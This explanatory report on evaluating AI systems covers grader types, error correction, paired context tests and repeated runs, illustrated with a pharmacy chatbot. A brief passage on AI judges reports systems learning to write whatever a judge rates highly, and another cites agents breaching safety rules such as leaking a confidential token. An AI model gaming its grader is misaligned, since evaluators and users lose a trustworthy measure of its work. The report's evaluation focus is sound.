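The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, grades by comparison instead of using a rubric. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional, and the score is the share they judge at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A comparison can catch faults that a rubric's author didn't think of, but it gives a developer less help than a rubric in deciding what to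 fix, and it depends heavily on how good that one professional was.

### What each kind of grader misses

The right grader depends on the kind of failure the evaluator is worried about.

| Grader | Cost | Noise | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | High to write, almost nothing to run | Usually none, because the same output gets the same verdict | Faults that no test covers, and good answers in an unexpected form |
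| AI judge | Low for each output | Verdicts vary with the judge and its instructions | Mistakes the judge would make itself, and outputs that merely look good |
| Expert who accepts or rejects | High for each output | Experts often disagree about borderline work | Small errors in long outputs, and how ordinary users will read them |
| Expert with a rubric | Highest, since somebody has to write the rubric | Lower, if the requirements are specific | Faults the rubric leaves out, and one grave fault among many satisfied requirements |

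Automated tests suit tasks with a checkable end result. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks agents by checking the final state of the software they worked in against fixed criteria, without an AI judge. But an agent can reach the right state in an unacceptable way. UA.News reports that in ShellBench, about 10% of the attempts that broadly produced the right result failed at least one safety requirement. In a task about handing over a laptop, agents failed to hide a confidential bank token 18.6% of the time. A program that checked only whether the handover notes were complete would have passed those attempts. The pharmacy faces a similar problem if its software checks only that a reply contains the right dose, because the reply could also tell the customer to take it twice as often as is safe.

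The usual argument for AI judges is that expert grading is slow and expensive. At two minutes a reply, a pharmacist would need 10 hours to mark 300 replies and 100 hours to mark 3,000. RAND, the policy research institute, compared five ways of having language models grade against a rubric, using four benchmarks that experts had already marked. It started from the premise that AI judges are biased, lack robustness and depart from expert judgement, especially in scientific and safety-critical fields.

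The triage critique shows how such a judge can go wrong even when its overall record looks good. The two AI judges agreed on 94.7% of the free-text replies in the main experiment. But when the researchers removed the exam rules and tested the original team's two emergencies, one judge chose the most urgent level and the other the least urgent for three of the 40 replies. Some of those replies may have been ambiguous, for instance by describing home care first and the warning signs for an ambulance afterwards. A patient would have had to interpret them too, so it is better to have a clinician review such replies than to average the two scores.

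Agreement between AI judges is also weaker evidence than agreement between people, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes. A judge may favour work like its own. In the research tasks Hong describes, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A system can also learn to write whatever an AI judge will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. The blogger thezvi says GPT-6.2 Astra is good at this in a review titled *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That is one commentator's impression, but an evaluator can easily guard against the problem by keeping the grading instructions secret from the vendor and using a judge from a different developer.

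Experts are a standard for checking other graders, but they are fallible. The maintainers rejected a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, and the clinicians who rated faulty transcriptions disagreed about some of them. A pharmacist who wrote the notes for the 300 enquiries will tend to look for what the notes contain when marking replies. If a second pharmacist marked 50 of the replies without seeing the first one's marks, the comparison would show how much of the chatbot's error rate comes from disagreement between pharmacists.

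### Adjusting for a grader that makes mistakes

An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can correct the score. Let $\pi$ be the true share of good outputs, $s$ the share of good outputs that the grader accepts, and $f$ the share of bad outputs that it also accepts. The grader will then accept a share

$$q = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

of all outputs, and solving for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

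Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. The adjustment in the maintainer study is this correction with $f = 0$, which assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good code but never accept bad code. If they accepted 10% of the bad code, a model with a raw score of 34% would have an adjusted score of 41% rather than 50%. The adjustment also assumes that reviewers are as strict with good AI-written code as with good human-written code.

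METR's published intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 changes, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 54% and 80%, and a raw score of 34% could mean an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. The main finding still holds, because even a baseline of 54% leaves an average gap of about 15 points between the automated tests and the maintainers.

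An AI judge can reject good replies or accept bad ones, and both error rates matter. Suppose the pharmacy's judge accepts 80% of 300 replies. A pharmacist then marks 100 of the 300 and finds that the judge accepted 95% of the good replies and half of the bad ones. The corrected share of good replies is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (0.95 − 0.50), or about 67%. About a third of the replies are therefore bad, although the judge rejected only 20%.

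The correction makes the estimate less precise. The 100 marked replies include only about 33 bad ones, too few to measure reliably how often the judge accepts a bad reply. With this and the other sampling errors, the margin of error on the 67% is about 18 points either way. If the pharmacist had marked all 300 replies, it would have been about five points. For a test of this size, using the AI judge saves a few hours of work but loses most of the information.

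A judge becomes worthwhile when there are many more outputs than an expert can read and the judge usually agrees with the expert. The evaluator then has the judge mark everything and the expert mark a random sample, and calculates

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on all outputs} + \text{average of (expert} - \text{judge) on the sample}$$

where each verdict is 1 or 0. The second term removes the judge's bias, whichever direction it runs in. Suppose the judge marks 3,000 replies and the pharmacist 300 of them. If the two agree 95% of the time, the margin of error is about three points, compared with five for the pharmacist's 300 marks alone. If they agree only 80% of the time, as in the example above, the margin stays at about five points and the judge has added almost nothing.

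The sample has to be random, and the pharmacist should mark it without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the pharmacist marked only replies that the judge rejected, the results would show how often the judge is too strict but not how often it is too lenient.

These corrections work for averages but do little for rare, severe failures, so the judge can't replace the pharmacist in checking for those. Suppose the judge passes 2,900 of the 3,000 replies, and the pharmacist reads a random 300 of those and finds nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the passed replies could still be dangerous. That would be 29 replies, and ten times the rate the pharmacy said it could tolerate.

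## Changing the context and watching the answer

Once the pharmacist has marked the chatbot's replies to 300 past enquiries, the pharmacy knows how often it does well on those enquiries as customers wrote them. The next customer may ask the same question after a long chat about something else, or may mention a pregnancy. To find out what difference this makes, an evaluator can run a paired test by asking the system the same question twice, with one change to the context, and comparing the advice.

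An irrelevant change should leave the advice alone. A relevant change should alter it, and alter it correctly. Suppose a customer asks whether they can take ibuprofen, a common painkiller, for a headache:

| Added to the conversation | Right effect on the advice |
|---|---|
| "I work in a school" | None |
| Twenty earlier messages about parking and opening hours | None |
| "I take warfarin" (a drug that thins the blood) | The chatbot should warn against combining the two |
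| "I'm eight months pregnant" | The chatbot should advise against ibuprofen |
| "I'm 67" | Pharmacists may disagree |

A test needs to change both relevant and irrelevant details, because a bad system can easily pass if only one kind changes. A chatbot that gives everyone the adult dose will give the same reply when any irrelevant detail changes. One that picks doses at random will change its reply almost every time a relevant detail changes, though rarely to the right dose.

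### Steady averages, unsteady answers

The purest irrelevant change to a question's context is adding meaningless text. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested this with ten texts made of random strings of letters, each 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 21,000 characters. It used 190 questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and 500 each from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) and SimpleQA (questions that ask for single facts). Eight models answered every question 20 times on its own and 20 times with a meaningless text in front of it, using each text twice.

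Average accuracy hardly changed for most models. On each of the four sets, it changed by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4. But many individual questions became much harder or much easier, and these changes cancelled out in the average.

Zhang and her co-workers therefore measured the change question by question. Let $\Delta_i$ be a model's accuracy on question $i$ with the meaningless texts, minus its accuracy without them. Their first measure, "instability", is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

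$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

The other, "worst-tail degradation", is the average loss among the tenth of questions that suffered most. If $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the largest loss, $\Delta_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on, and $m$ is a tenth of $N$, then

$$\mathcal{W} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, five lose 60 points, five gain 60 and the other 90 stay the same. The mean change is zero, but the mean absolute change is (5 × 60 + 5 × 60) ÷ 100, or 6 points. The worst tenth consists of the five questions that lost 60 points and five that did not change, so its mean loss is 30 points. That figure depends on the fraction chosen, since the worst twentieth has a mean loss of 60.

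The results for five of the models on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points after a correction for chance, were:

| Model | Accuracy without the texts | Mean change | Average absolute change | Mean loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
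| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by about 20 points. The largest loss in the study was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, which would take a question from 90% right to 37% right. Some averages also changed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA.

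These changes matter even when the average stays the same, because some errors do more harm than others. If the five questions that lose 60 points are about children's doses and the five that gain 60 are about opening hours, the chatbot has become much more dangerous.

The pharmacy can't rely on a test of another model to find the questions that are fragile for its own. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' question-by-question changes averaged 0.00 across pairs of models. Chance alone doesn't explain this, because each model's own changes were fairly repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues split a model's runs in half, the correlation between the halves ranged from 0.60 to 0.87. An evaluator would probably have to redo the test after switching models. A model's uncertainty is a modest clue to which questions are fragile. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that the model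 sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong when they were asked alone, but uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

### Taking chance out of the measures

Both measures come out above zero even if the added text has no effect. A model's answers vary from run to run, and absolute values stop the random gains and losses from cancelling. Picking out the worst tenth also selects questions that did badly by chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 12.5 points on average, even when the question is unchanged.

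The correction estimates how large the measures would be by chance alone. For each question, the researchers drew results at random from the runs without added text, labelled some "without text" and others "with text", and calculated both measures. They did this 1,000 times, averaged each measure, and subtracted the averages from the real values. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the raw loss in the worst tenth was 20.6 points, and chance accounted for 10.6, which leaves 10.0. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, the raw loss was 65.3 points, and chance accounted for 12.1.

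They also checked the result by using half of the runs to pick the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. This is like choosing the best model on half of a benchmark and scoring it on the rest. The loss was 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Mistral Large 3, so subtracting the chance effect had not exaggerated either figure. The range around 61.7 is wide, from 40.0 to 74.8, because a tenth of 190 questions is only 19.

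### What the instability depends on

Most of these models answered without reasoning first, which made them look less stable than they can be. When GPT-5.4 reasoned a little before answering, both measures fell sharply. More reasoning did not steadily help, and some questions still had large losses. On MMLU-Pro, asking GPT-4.1 to write out its steps cut the average absolute change from 4.3 points to 1.3 and the loss in the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. Evaluators should therefore test with the reasoning setting that customers will get.

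Adding just ten tokens of nonsense changed some answers, though mostly not the same ones that 10,000 tokens changed. The team also tried random web pages, random real tokens, and a history of 20 other questions and answers from the same set. The question-and-answer history produced the largest average absolute change and is the most similar to a long chatbot conversation. Different kinds of text affected partly the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. For its own test, the pharmacy could use real earlier messages, or a leaflet that the search tool fetched for the wrong medicine.

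A more accurate model does not necessarily give steadier answers. Google's open model Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% on an older version of MMLU before its final stages of training and 78.5% afterwards. Over the same stages, the loss in its worst tenth of questions rose from 24.5 points to 40.7. Part of the rise may be because a model that knows more answers has more correct answers to lose.

### Details about a person that should not matter

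Medical questions usually come with facts about the patient, some of which have no bearing on the right advice. Omar and colleagues ran a large test of such details, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 and summarized in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, varying the patient's social background but not the clinical facts. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

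The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They suggested mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences. Random variation would have changed the recommendations in every direction, so a consistent shift for one group is a separate and more worrying result.

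Many studies don't compare the effect of changing a detail with the effect of rewording the case. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who changes a patient's gender, sees some diagnoses change, and concludes that the model is sensitive to gender. Some diagnoses would also have changed if the evaluator had only reworded the case. The paper recommends measuring how often harmless rewordings change the answer and attributing to gender only the changes beyond that rate.

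*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) also used doctors as a comparison. Physicians and models both judged the original and altered versions of patients' cases, deciding whether each patient could manage alone, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Because a rewrite might accidentally change something medically important, the researchers repeated their analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. The physicians' performance moved by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the models still got substantially worse. Selecting cases this way explains some of the physicians' steadiness but not the models' decline, so the models were changing their advice in cases where most doctors saw no reason to.

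### When the answer ought to change

The opposite failure is the contextual error, where a detail should have changed the advice and didn't. In *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Li and colleagues sort the risks by specialty, place and social circumstances. The paper argues for a new kind of system and contains no measurements, but its cases are good material for pairs.

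In one example, a patient has both neurological and lung symptoms. A neurologist and a lung specialist may each consider only the diseases of their own field and miss a single disorder that explains all the symptoms. An evaluator could give a model the neurological symptoms alone, then both sets together, and check whether the list of possible diagnoses changes.

Where a patient lives can matter as much as their symptoms. The World Health Organization recommends preventive isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, for people with HIV who live where tuberculosis is common, so two patients with identical records could need different advice if they live in different countries. Li and colleagues also discuss an international scoring system for organ function, which they think should account for how common a disease is in each region but should not score people differently by sex or race without a medical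 reason. Whether a detail is relevant therefore depends on the question.

In the social case, a patient with severe symptoms has not followed up on a referral to a cancer specialist. The obvious advice, a reminder to book the appointment, is useless if the patient lives far from the clinic and has no transport or childcare. A system that knows about these obstacles should suggest something else. The study that sent actors to physicians found that human doctors often fail this kind of test too.

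Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, have failed in this way. In January 2026 the Guardian reported on a search for the normal range for liver blood tests. The summary listed numbers without allowing for the reader's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’*. Experts warned that seriously ill people might wrongly think their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, said that people can have normal results on these tests and still have serious liver disease.

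Google removed the summaries for that search and a similar one. Its spokesperson did not comment on individual removals, but said that Google's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. This may well be true, since a range can be correct for some group of adults. The charity's objection was about readers outside that group comparing their own numbers with the range.

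The bare search includes no age or sex, so the summary could not have given each reader the right range. It could still have stated that the range varies and that readers should go by the one on their own laboratory report. An evaluator can test this by deleting a relevant detail from a question and checking whether the system asks for it or at least mentions that it matters.

*Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) describes another of the Guardian's examples, in which a summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. Doctors often recommend the opposite. The summary may have repeated common advice for the general public that should be reversed for people with this illness.

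The removals also left gaps, as the Guardian still got summaries when it searched for "lft reference range", where "lft" stands for liver function test. TechCrunch found none when it tried the queries soon afterwards, according to Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries*. None of these reports estimates how often the summaries mislead people. In November the same charity, now called Liver UK (2026), signed an open letter asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information and monitoring of its effects on patients.

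### Graders who know who is asking

An evaluator can also keep the reply the same and change what the grader knows about the user. If the grader's verdict depends on who asked, a score given without that information is weak evidence of how good the reply is for any particular user.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48 health and money questions inspired by Reddit posts. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be isolated and chronically ill, with debt and a low income. An AI model scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

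For clients with low vulnerability, scores were about the same or slightly higher when the grader saw the profile. For the most vulnerable clients, scores fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). This happened with all three models and on both subjects.

People often explain their situation when they ask for advice, which could narrow the gap. In a follow-up experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. They used either the facts that professionals thought most relevant to safe advice or the ones that ordinary users expected to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped. For the most vulnerable clients, the scores rose from 3 to nearly 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user.

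Nobody checked the AI grader against human experts in this study, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The grader might also mark down any answer when the profile lists enough troubles, even irrelevant ones. An evaluator could test for that by giving the grader a profile with equally serious troubles that don't bear on the question, such as heavy debt for a question about a sprained ankle. If the score still fell, the drop would be due more to the grader than to the answer.

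Human graders seem to react less strongly to added context than AI graders do. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,881 vague questions, such as whether coffee is good for you, and wrote follow-up questions and answers that supplied the missing facts, such as high blood pressure. Graders then compared answers from three pairs of models that were current in 2024. When the AI graders saw the extra facts, the model they preferred changed in all three pairs, though the answers were the same. The human graders, who judged 100 questions for each pair, preferred the same model with or without the extra facts in every pair.

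When the models also received the extra facts and could adapt their answers, the human graders switched their preference in two of the three pairs. In that experiment, the graders' preferences depended more on whether the models used the facts than on whether the graders knew them. With only 100 questions per pair, the sample may have been too small to detect some shifts in the human graders' preferences.

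AI graders may also ignore information that ought to change their verdicts. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models that label requests as safe or unsafe. The models handled two kinds of context as a good grader should. Irrelevant background information did no noticeable harm, and explanations of new slang raised their F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, by 0.06 on average.

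The graders did badly when the researchers changed the safety policy. One new policy counted any mention of sexual content as unsafe and any mention of self-harm as safe. Another counted every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a neutral one. On one set of prompts in several languages, the graders should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow these policies, but they changed about 5%. They changed more than twice as many, and so partly followed the same rules, when the instructions did not mention safety and asked them only to sort requests into categories 1 and 2. Alloula and colleagues conclude that the graders were mostly applying the idea of safety they had learned in training.

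The pharmacy could have the same trouble if it tells an AI judge to fail any reply that gives a dose without asking who the medicine is for. The judge may still pass replies that break this rule but look helpful. To find out, the evaluator can choose 50 replies that a pharmacist fails under this rule but passes under a laxer one, then have the judge mark them under each rule. If the judge's verdicts barely change, it isn't following the pharmacy's rule.

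### Building the pairs

The pairs should start from real enquiries, so that the test covers what customers ask. A pharmacist can go through each enquiry and list which details should change the advice, which should not, and which are hard to judge. The pharmacist should do this before anyone sees the replies, because almost any change in advice is easy to justify afterwards.

Each variant should differ from the original in a single detail. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) starts with a case that omits the patient's background and adds one phrase, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter. Symptoms, vital signs and examination findings stay the same. If the evaluator changed the patient's language and insurance together, no one could tell which change had altered the answer.

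Changing a detail in the middle of a case is riskier than adding one at the end, because the rest of the case may no longer fit. For example, a note edited to give a patient dangerously low blood pressure may still describe the patient chatting cheerfully with the nurse. The tools that make the change can also introduce mistakes. *DeVisE* (2025) altered one item at a time in hospital admission notes, producing 166,731 variants. The researchers used a language model to find the vital signs in the notes, and a human check found that about 5% were wrong. The researchers corrected these by hand. Without the corrections, some changes in the tested models' answers would have been sensible reactions to errors in the notes.

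Realism and relevance need separate checks. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model had to make the smallest plausible change to a case that would make a different answer correct. For a question about the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, it changed the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which is a good variant because the dose depends on weight. In another case, it changed a 24-year-old man to a woman of the same age. An AI judge gave this change full marks for plausibility, but the right answer stayed the same. Malaviya and colleagues had people check a sample of their invented details. The checkers rated about 90% of the sets of answers realistic but only about 76% of the follow-up questions important, so roughly a quarter of the details might not have mattered to a good reply.

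Too few runs can make a consistent system look inconsistent. If a chatbot gets a question right 90% of the time, and you run the original and the variant once each, one will be right and the other wrong about 18% of the time, even if the added detail has no effect. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese language models, used 25 runs for each of 32 versions of 19 medical cases. The pharmacy could use fewer runs. With 60 pairs and five runs of each version, it would have 600 replies, which would take about 20 hours to mark at two minutes each. The pharmacy would also need to test some harmless rewordings to see how much the answers vary when the meaning stays the same.

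The evaluator can then count how many pairs went from a good reply to a bad one and how many went the other way. If an irrelevant detail has no consistent effect, the two counts should be about equal. A split of 12 to 3 or more lopsided would come up by chance about 4% of the time, so it would be decent evidence that the detail makes replies worse or better. A split of 12 to 12 would mean the detail has no consistent effect in either direction. But if the rewordings produced only five changes in all, those 24 changes are a sign of instability that an average conceals.

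Relevant details need a stricter standard, because overlooking a pregnancy or a blood thinner can injure someone. Even if the advice changed in all 50 pairs where it should have, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. The evaluator should also check that the new advice is correct, since a chatbot might respond to "she is two years old" by halving the adult dose, which is wrong for a two-year-old.

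Experts will not always agree on which details matter. The Chinese study used cases such as chest pain, headache and abdominal pain because the patient's background should have little or no bearing on them, and varied details including the patient's sex. But a doctor who sees a young woman with abdominal pain will usually consider pregnancy, so a different list of diagnoses for her isn't necessarily bias. It is safest to have two or three experts judge both versions of each case separately, without telling them which detail changed. If they all change their advice, or all keep it, the evaluator knows what to expect from the system. If they disagree, as pharmacists might about ibuprofen for a 67-year-old, the evaluator can leave the pair out of the failure count and report how many such pairs there were.

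## Repeating the test

An evaluator who runs each task once can't distinguish a task the system always completes from one it completes half the time, because both can result in a pass.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent that attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. On a set of 50 tasks, results varied between runs on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent.

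Agents are especially likely to vary between runs because each action depends on the results of earlier ones, so a tiny early difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of the same model on the same bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. The "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, was set to zero, but rounding errors in the hardware and the way servers group requests can still make runs diverge.

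Researchers ran three coding models in two scaffolds on 500 tasks, repeating each combination of settings ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten overall scores was 2.2 to 6 percentage points above the worst. A developer who ran the benchmark once could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

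Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. Agent A always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent B succeeds four times in five on every task. Their accuracy is the same, but repeated runs tell them apart:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of five successes in a row on a random task | 0.80 | 0.33 |
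| Chance of at least one success in five attempts at a random task | 0.80 | 0.9997 |

Outcome consistency is a measure from the agent study by Rabanser and colleagues. If $p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed, and there are $T$ tasks, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Every task adds 1 for Agent A and (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, for Agent B. Agent A will succeed five times in a row on any of the 80% of tasks it can do, while Agent B has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, of doing so on any task.

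Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how likely an agent is to succeed repeatedly. If an agent's accuracy is $a$, its chance of succeeding $k$ times in a row on a randomly chosen task is between $a^k$ and $a$. For 80% accuracy and five attempts, that is between 33% and 80%.

A user who brings five different random tasks would see no difference, since either agent would complete all five about a third of the time. The difference matters when the same request comes up repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, so customers in identical situations get different answers. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to work around the failures. A pharmacy could find out which requests Agent A fails and send them to a pharmacist, but it can't tell in advance when Agent B will fail.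 If someone can easily recognize a good result, though, they can keep asking Agent B until it succeeds, which doesn't work with Agent A on the tasks it can't do.

Some agents also fail consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on multi-stage analysis, with three attempts at each task. For one type of task, 11 of the agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on at most 11% of them.

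### Measuring consistency with a few runs

Small numbers of runs make agents look steadier than they are. With five runs per task, Agent B's outcome consistency would come out at about 0.49 on average, although the true value is 0.36. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 when it should score zero. If $m$ is the measured value and $K$ the number of runs per task, the corrected value is

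$$\frac{Km-1}{K-1}$$

which turns 0.49 back into 0.36.

Estimates of success in a row have a similar problem. Suppose an agent completes a task in 16 of 20 runs. Raising 16/20 to the fifth power gives 33%, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why that is too high on average. The estimate reuses the same runs as if they were new ones. The unbiased method counts what share of all possible groups of five different runs contain only successes. With $c$ successes in $N$ runs, this is

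$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

or 28% in the example. The evaluator should do this task by task and then take the average. Raising the overall accuracy to the fifth power would give Agent A a score of 33% when it deserves 80%.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested each of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles an airline's customer service, with a simulated customer and a database of bookings. The researchers ran every task five times and used another model to reword each task five ways, with the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users make. They also made tools fail, renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

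They sorted their twelve measures into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Outcome consistency, similarity of the actions taken and of their order, steadiness of cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small disturbances? | Accuracy with the disturbance divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1 |
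| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence (0 to 1) and outcome (0 or 1) |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 minus the share of tasks with a breach times the average severity of breaches |

The overall score is the average of the first three rows. It excludes safety because an average hides rare catastrophes, but the safety score has the same weakness. That score gives a high-severity breach a weight of 1 and a low-severity breach 0.25, so an agent with high-severity breaches in 1% of tasks and another with low-severity breaches in 4% would both score 0.99. A buyer should look at the number of serious breaches instead.

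Reliability rose slowly and unevenly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

Sensitivity to rewording varied a lot between models and was higher on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can start a completely different web search. Most models coped well with tool faults, but the test was easier than it sounds because the software handled most faults itself. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls, and according to their published pseudocode, the software then retried up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would have ended in an error that the agent had to handle.

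The newest models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common breach. Calibration also improved, particularly in Anthropic's models, so average confidence came closer to the actual success rate. But on GAIA the models became no better at telling which tasks they would fail, and some recent ones were worse. On τ-bench, for most models, keeping only the answers with the highest confidence would have worked no better than picking answers at random.

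Newer agents can fail less often than older ones even though reliability has risen slowly. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time is more useful, but its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. The measures deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, so reliability is likely to lag somewhat while models are learning tasks they still sometimes fail. Buyers who care about the probability of failure need both the accuracy and consistency figures.

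Faulty tasks also distorted the scores. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all agents, and predictability and safety rose for almost all. The rise in predictability makes sense, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve. A wrong answer key can even raise the consistency score, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is marked wrong all five times, which counts as consistent. Removing the faulty tasks also made the scores less precise. With only 26 tasks, the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% is about 15 points.

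### Five wordings of the same question

Rewording a request is similar to adding irrelevant context, except that the evaluator changes the request itself while keeping its meaning. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models, the kind that can run on a laptop, on 500 examples from each of five benchmarks. They presented each example in five forms: a plain wording, one with the instructions in a different place, one with three worked examples, one with no explicit instruction, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. For ten of the models, they measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy across the first four forms.

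| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap in sorting film reviews (points) | Gap in science questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 | 45.6 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 7.0 | 91.6 | 56.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 50.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 |

With 500 examples, chance can produce a gap of a few points, such as Qwen-2.5-3B's 2.8, but not a gap of 50. Larger models did not consistently have smaller gaps. The correlation between model size and gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the five benchmarks, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

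The step-by-step wording shows how a scoring program can mark correct answers as wrong. Accuracy on the science questions fell by 72% to 88% of its former value, leaving four of the five models below random guessing. The program read the first character of each answer, but the models now began with words such as "Let" or "First". When the researchers extracted the final answer from the same outputs, nearly all of the lost accuracy came back. The very large gaps for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which has learned to reason before it answers, may have a similar cause. Anyone who finds that a system is sensitive to wording should read some of the "wrong" answers before concluding that the model failed.

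These are small models, and a buyer of a leading model should expect narrower gaps, though they may not vanish. In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) wrote algebra problems as stories, as equations and as sentences describing equations. Five larger models, including GPT-5.2, sometimes solved a problem in one form and failed it in another, even at a temperature of zero.

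### Whether two benchmarks are enough

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, each with one scaffold, cover little of what agents do. A newer paper, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), fills part of that gap with 507 office tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, bank IT support, and support for a consulting firm's staff. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a database, and a program checks whether the final records are right and nothing else has changed. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

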